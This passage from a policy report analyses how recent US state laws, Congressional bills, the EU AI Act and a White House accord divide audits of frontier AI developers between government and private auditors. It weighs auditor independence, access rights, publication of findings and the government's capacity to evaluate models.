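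Even the number of assessments is unknown. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to METR's relationships with developers as well as to technical details. For work on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which company they are working with, and they discuss it under a codename. These precautions make developers more willing to share information, but an assessment that ended in a dispute could leave no public record.

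The published cases also can't show what would have happened without the evaluators. OpenAI might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent a week later, or an attacker might have found them first. The cases don't show how often evaluators miss problems either. As far as the published accounts show, nobody planted faults in these assessments to test whether METR would find them, and no second team repeated METR's work with the same access.

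Evaluators could make the record more complete without revealing secrets. Each year, they could each publish how many assessments they had started, finished and released, and how many a developer had vetoed or cut short. Because there are only a few developers, readers might guess which company was responsible, so companies would probably have to agree to this reporting before the work began.

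## How recent laws and bills divide the work between government and private auditors

Since the spring of 2026, three American states have passed laws on audits of AI developers, and members of Congress have proposed several more. A law the European Union adopted in 2024 gives it the power to test models. These laws and bills show what legislators wanted, or could find enough votes for, but not whether the audits work, because most of those audits have not begun.

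### California's register and voluntary tier

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. This would presumably include checking whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, the state's earlier law on frontier AI. It might not include testing whether the developer's model can help with a cyberattack, unless the framework commits the developer to such tests.

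Registered auditors may not assess their own earlier work, and they must keep records for ten years and describe the limits of each audit, according to a law firm's summary published by Mondaq. To register, they tell the agency about their services, procedures and any certificates they hold. The summary mentions no test of competence, so registration looks closer to a disclosure requirement than a licence.

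SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The same agency must publish criteria for designating them. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from those companies, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

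SB 813 offers developers a modest reward for having an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A judge might treat the audit as a sign of care, but a victim could also cite one that found a fault the developer ignored. Ball's plan offered developers much firmer protection. Medical-device makers made little use of the FDA's optional scheme for private inspection, so SB 813 alone may not persuade many AI developers to volunteer.

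Earlier versions of California's SB 813 went further. One, described in a State Assembly analysis, would have had a state commission write two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and one for going well beyond them. Another would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still thought it premature for California to have its own framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Legislature passed the weaker version on 30 August, although LawAI reported that the bill had failed.

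Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. The criteria for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028, and the main work on the register by 1 December 2027 instead of January 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also convened experts to consider stricter rules, including whether frontier developers should have to host an IVO on their premises, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

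The resulting report, published on 18 November, proposes making the voluntary system compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and should consider assigning them to developers. Gillian Hadfield, whose regulatory markets proposal lets developers choose among licensed private regulators, was one of four experts who advised on the report. The report treats developers' choice of auditor as a possible threat to independence, though this doesn't prove that Hadfield has changed her mind.

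The report also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would presumably be highest on the most thorough audits, which is odd in a system meant to encourage them, though frontier developers could easily afford it.

These are still only recommendations. Legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention audits in the remarks CalMatters quotes.

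### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois already requires at least part of what California's experts have recommended. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) describes the requirement as the first of its kind.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety plan. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company with an undemanding plan can pass such an audit easily.

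Few rules govern who may do the audits. James and Chase Malackowski list them in an opinion article in The Korea Times. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand frontier safety, and share no financial interest with the developer. There is no licence, register or disciplinary board. The Malackowskis founded a company that works in AI assurance, so they might gain from a new profession, but the rules do leave a gap. An accounting firm could hire a few specialists to meet the conditions and then confine itself to paperwork, as the largest firms mostly did under the EU's DSA.

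The Malackowskis also think the law rules out many specialist evaluators because they have research relationships with developers. That reading seems too broad, since a research partnership is not necessarily a financial interest. It is harder to say whether METR has such an interest, because it gets free use of developers' models.

They defend the law with two historical examples. An insurance investigator opened what became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products, and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built a profession of auditors around company accounts. In their view, someone first finds a way to measure a new technology, and then a profession forms around the measurement. Illinois has reversed this order by requiring audits before people have agreed on how to measure the safety of a frontier model. The deadline might push people to develop good methods, or to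 settle for whatever they can check by 2028.

Connecticut's law is closer to California's. It creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. LawAI reports that certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Five verifiers should be fairly easy to supervise, and the pilot could produce useful evidence if the state paid someone to repeat a sample of their audits.

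### The European Union's reserve power

The EU's AI Act gives more of the work to government. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, and they must be independent of AI developers. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

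These experts would be publicly appointed auditors who could examine a frontier model without depending on its developer for the job. None of the three American state laws provides for this. If the experts found a problem, the Commission could require the developer to fix it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only in August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement to judge.

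A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers more routine work. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to testing the models themselves. The developer chooses the evaluator and can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception made sense when there were very few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to search hard.

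This division partly matches the one Stein and colleagues recommend. However, they would involve a public body or its appointees in the most critical tests by default, whereas the AI Office decides case by case whether to evaluate a model.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The best known began as part of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems.

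Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers:

- **Large developers** have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI, both over three years. They must publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to check that they follow it. This auditor needs relevant experience but no licence.
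- **Very large developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. They also need an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether they have done enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials may raise this threshold but not lower it. Better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing power, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold and not be covered.

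Trahan has since revised the bill. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), reports that her version would not set binding federal safety standards or override stronger state laws, but would let the government block dangerous models.

The other two proposals rely more on government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer.

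Obernolte had hoped for a December vote on a package of AI bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which may improve the chances of stricter proposals.

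An audit requirement is probably the easiest part of a bill to pass. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, told Saxena's outlet that outside auditing appeals to large developers and safety advocates. The two groups may agree less about who should choose the auditor.

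### The voluntary accord

While these bills were pending, the White House reached a voluntary agreement with developers in September 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the agreement encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It did not specify who would fund the auditors, what they could see or whom they would report to.

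In December six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review its compliance by that same day (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement has no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor a month before the standards are due.

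The accord does have the advantage of speed, since all six companies should have auditors a year before Illinois's audits begin in 2028. If the companies published their contracts with auditors, legislators could learn what access auditors get and which terms cause trouble.

### The designs side by side

A dash marks a point that the sources named above do not cover.

| Design | Is an audit required? | Who chooses and pays? | Who approves auditors? | What access is guaranteed? | What is published? | What follows a bad finding? |
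|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Developer | State registers auditors and designates IVOs | None under SB 813 | Auditors' details, not their findings | Auditor lists remedies |
| Illinois | Yearly from 2028 | Developer | Nobody | — | — | — |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Typically the developer | State, up to five IVOs | — | — | — |
| EU AI Act | If the AI Office decides to evaluate | Commission | Commission | Model and source code, on request | No general duty to publish evaluations | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw; fines |
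| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Nobody in advance | Adequate access for the tests | Summaries where needed | Developer must reduce the risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Yearly, plus IVO assessments for the largest | Developer | Commerce Department licenses IVOs only | Full access in the June draft | Safety framework; IVO reports go to officials | IVO prescribes corrections |
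| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations | — | — | — | — | Government can block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | — | — | — | — | Government can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government | Government | On-site presence | — | Government can block the model |
| September accord | No, but six companies have pledged one | Developer | Nobody | None specified | None specified | Board committee reviews compliance |

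### Letting developers choose their auditors

Most of these designs let the developer choose its auditor, the arrangement that evidence from other industries casts the most doubt on. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where a plant could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Bans on a shared financial interest, as in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, don't solve it either, because they have to allow the audit fee. Even evaluators who take no fees feel some pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports.

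Fathom (2026), which backed SB 813 and praises the FRONTIER Act, supports this choice because it expects competition to keep verifiers' methods up to date. Developers' fees are also available immediately, whereas a public fund would need a budget or a levy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model".

None of this requires developers to pick their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and California's experts suggest that officials might assign the audits.

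One argument for keeping audits voluntary comes from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that volunteer for tests for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. The FDA's experience with medical devices supports her on participation, but the DSA audits suggest that O'Shaughnessy is right about how companies and auditors treat compulsory checks. A law could reduce this problem by specifying some of the tests, so that even the minimum would be useful.

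### Access and publication

SB 813 gives an IVO no right of access, and the digest of AB 1405 mentions none for other auditors. An auditor in California will therefore see only what its contract with the developer allows. This is a serious omission, because every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed guarantees some access. It may be deliberate, since a right of access would make little sense while developers can refuse an audit. If California makes audits compulsory, it will need to add that right.

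The state's rules require more disclosure about auditors' methods than about their findings. Each year, an IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature on its standards, methods and any relevant changes in its funding. If it redacts anything, it must normally describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. But SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the result of an audit, and under AB 1405 the auditor gives its report to the auditee. A developer could commission an audit and keep an unfavourable result to itself, as some employers did in New York City.

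Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would send their reports to federal officials, and state attorneys general could request them. This would make it much harder to hide a bad result from the government, though not necessarily from the public.

### Deciding what is safe enough

Audits in New York and the EU had little force where the law did not define a good result. California removed the provisions that would have supplied such a definition when it dropped the proposed state commission, and its experts now recommend that the state set standards.

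The July version of the FRONTIER Act does contain a standard, but an IVO would find it hard to apply. A developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of disaster is below

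$10 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1 per cent.

If the model were twice as useful, it could pass with twice the risk. Many people would accept some trade-off, but few would want a company hired by the developer to weigh a new medicine against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. That is a political judgement, so Mendelson's warning about private bodies making policy applies fully. Also, no one can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance.

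The July text would also require officials to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days of passage. This more modest measure might do more good, because it would stop a company from passing its yearly audit by promising very little in its framework.

### Checking the auditors

The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a good incentive to report problems. The Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A lenient report therefore puts the IVO's whole business at risk. But, as with regulatory markets, the threat works only if officials can detect poor work, and they would probably have to repeat some of the IVO's tests to do so.

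SB 813 requires California's agency to write procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, poor standards or false statements, but it doesn't require the agency to repeat any of the IVO's work. Under AB 1405, people can report an auditor's misconduct and the agency can investigate. New York's bias law showed that a complaints system may catch little. A developer has no reason to complain about an auditor that was too lenient, and people outside the company will seldom know that it was. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, and AB 1405 sensibly bars auditors from punishing employees who report misconduct.

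Fathom's one criticism of the July bill is that it lets the government act only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom wants the government to be able to press developers to close gaps earlier. Without that power, an IVO might find a serious weakness, the developer might ignore it, and officials might be unable to intervene. The Gujarat evidence supports this concern, since plants there cut their pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them.

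### Whether government has the staff

The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act avoid much of the conflict of interest by giving government the decisive role, but they depend on officials being able to judge frontier models, and events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that they can. In June President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any compulsory licence, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

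Later that month, Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the system had become compulsory in practice. He wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. According to Ball, officials did not seem to know what a developer would have to do to satisfy them. He also wrote that they had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him and had reportedly ordered much of its staff to stop work. Ball is not a neutral witness, since he has long argued for private governance and his essay carries a disclaimer that it does not speak for OpenAI, but his account describes what an approval system would look like without published standards or enough engineers.

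Money could help, and the June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. If all of it went on staff at $250,000 a year each, it would pay for 400 people, in line with the hundreds that Stein and colleagues suggested. The agency would still have to find and keep them. If it couldn't, safe models might be held back for months under the MONITOR Act, or dangerous ones let through after a hasty review, and the IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would be largely unsupervised.
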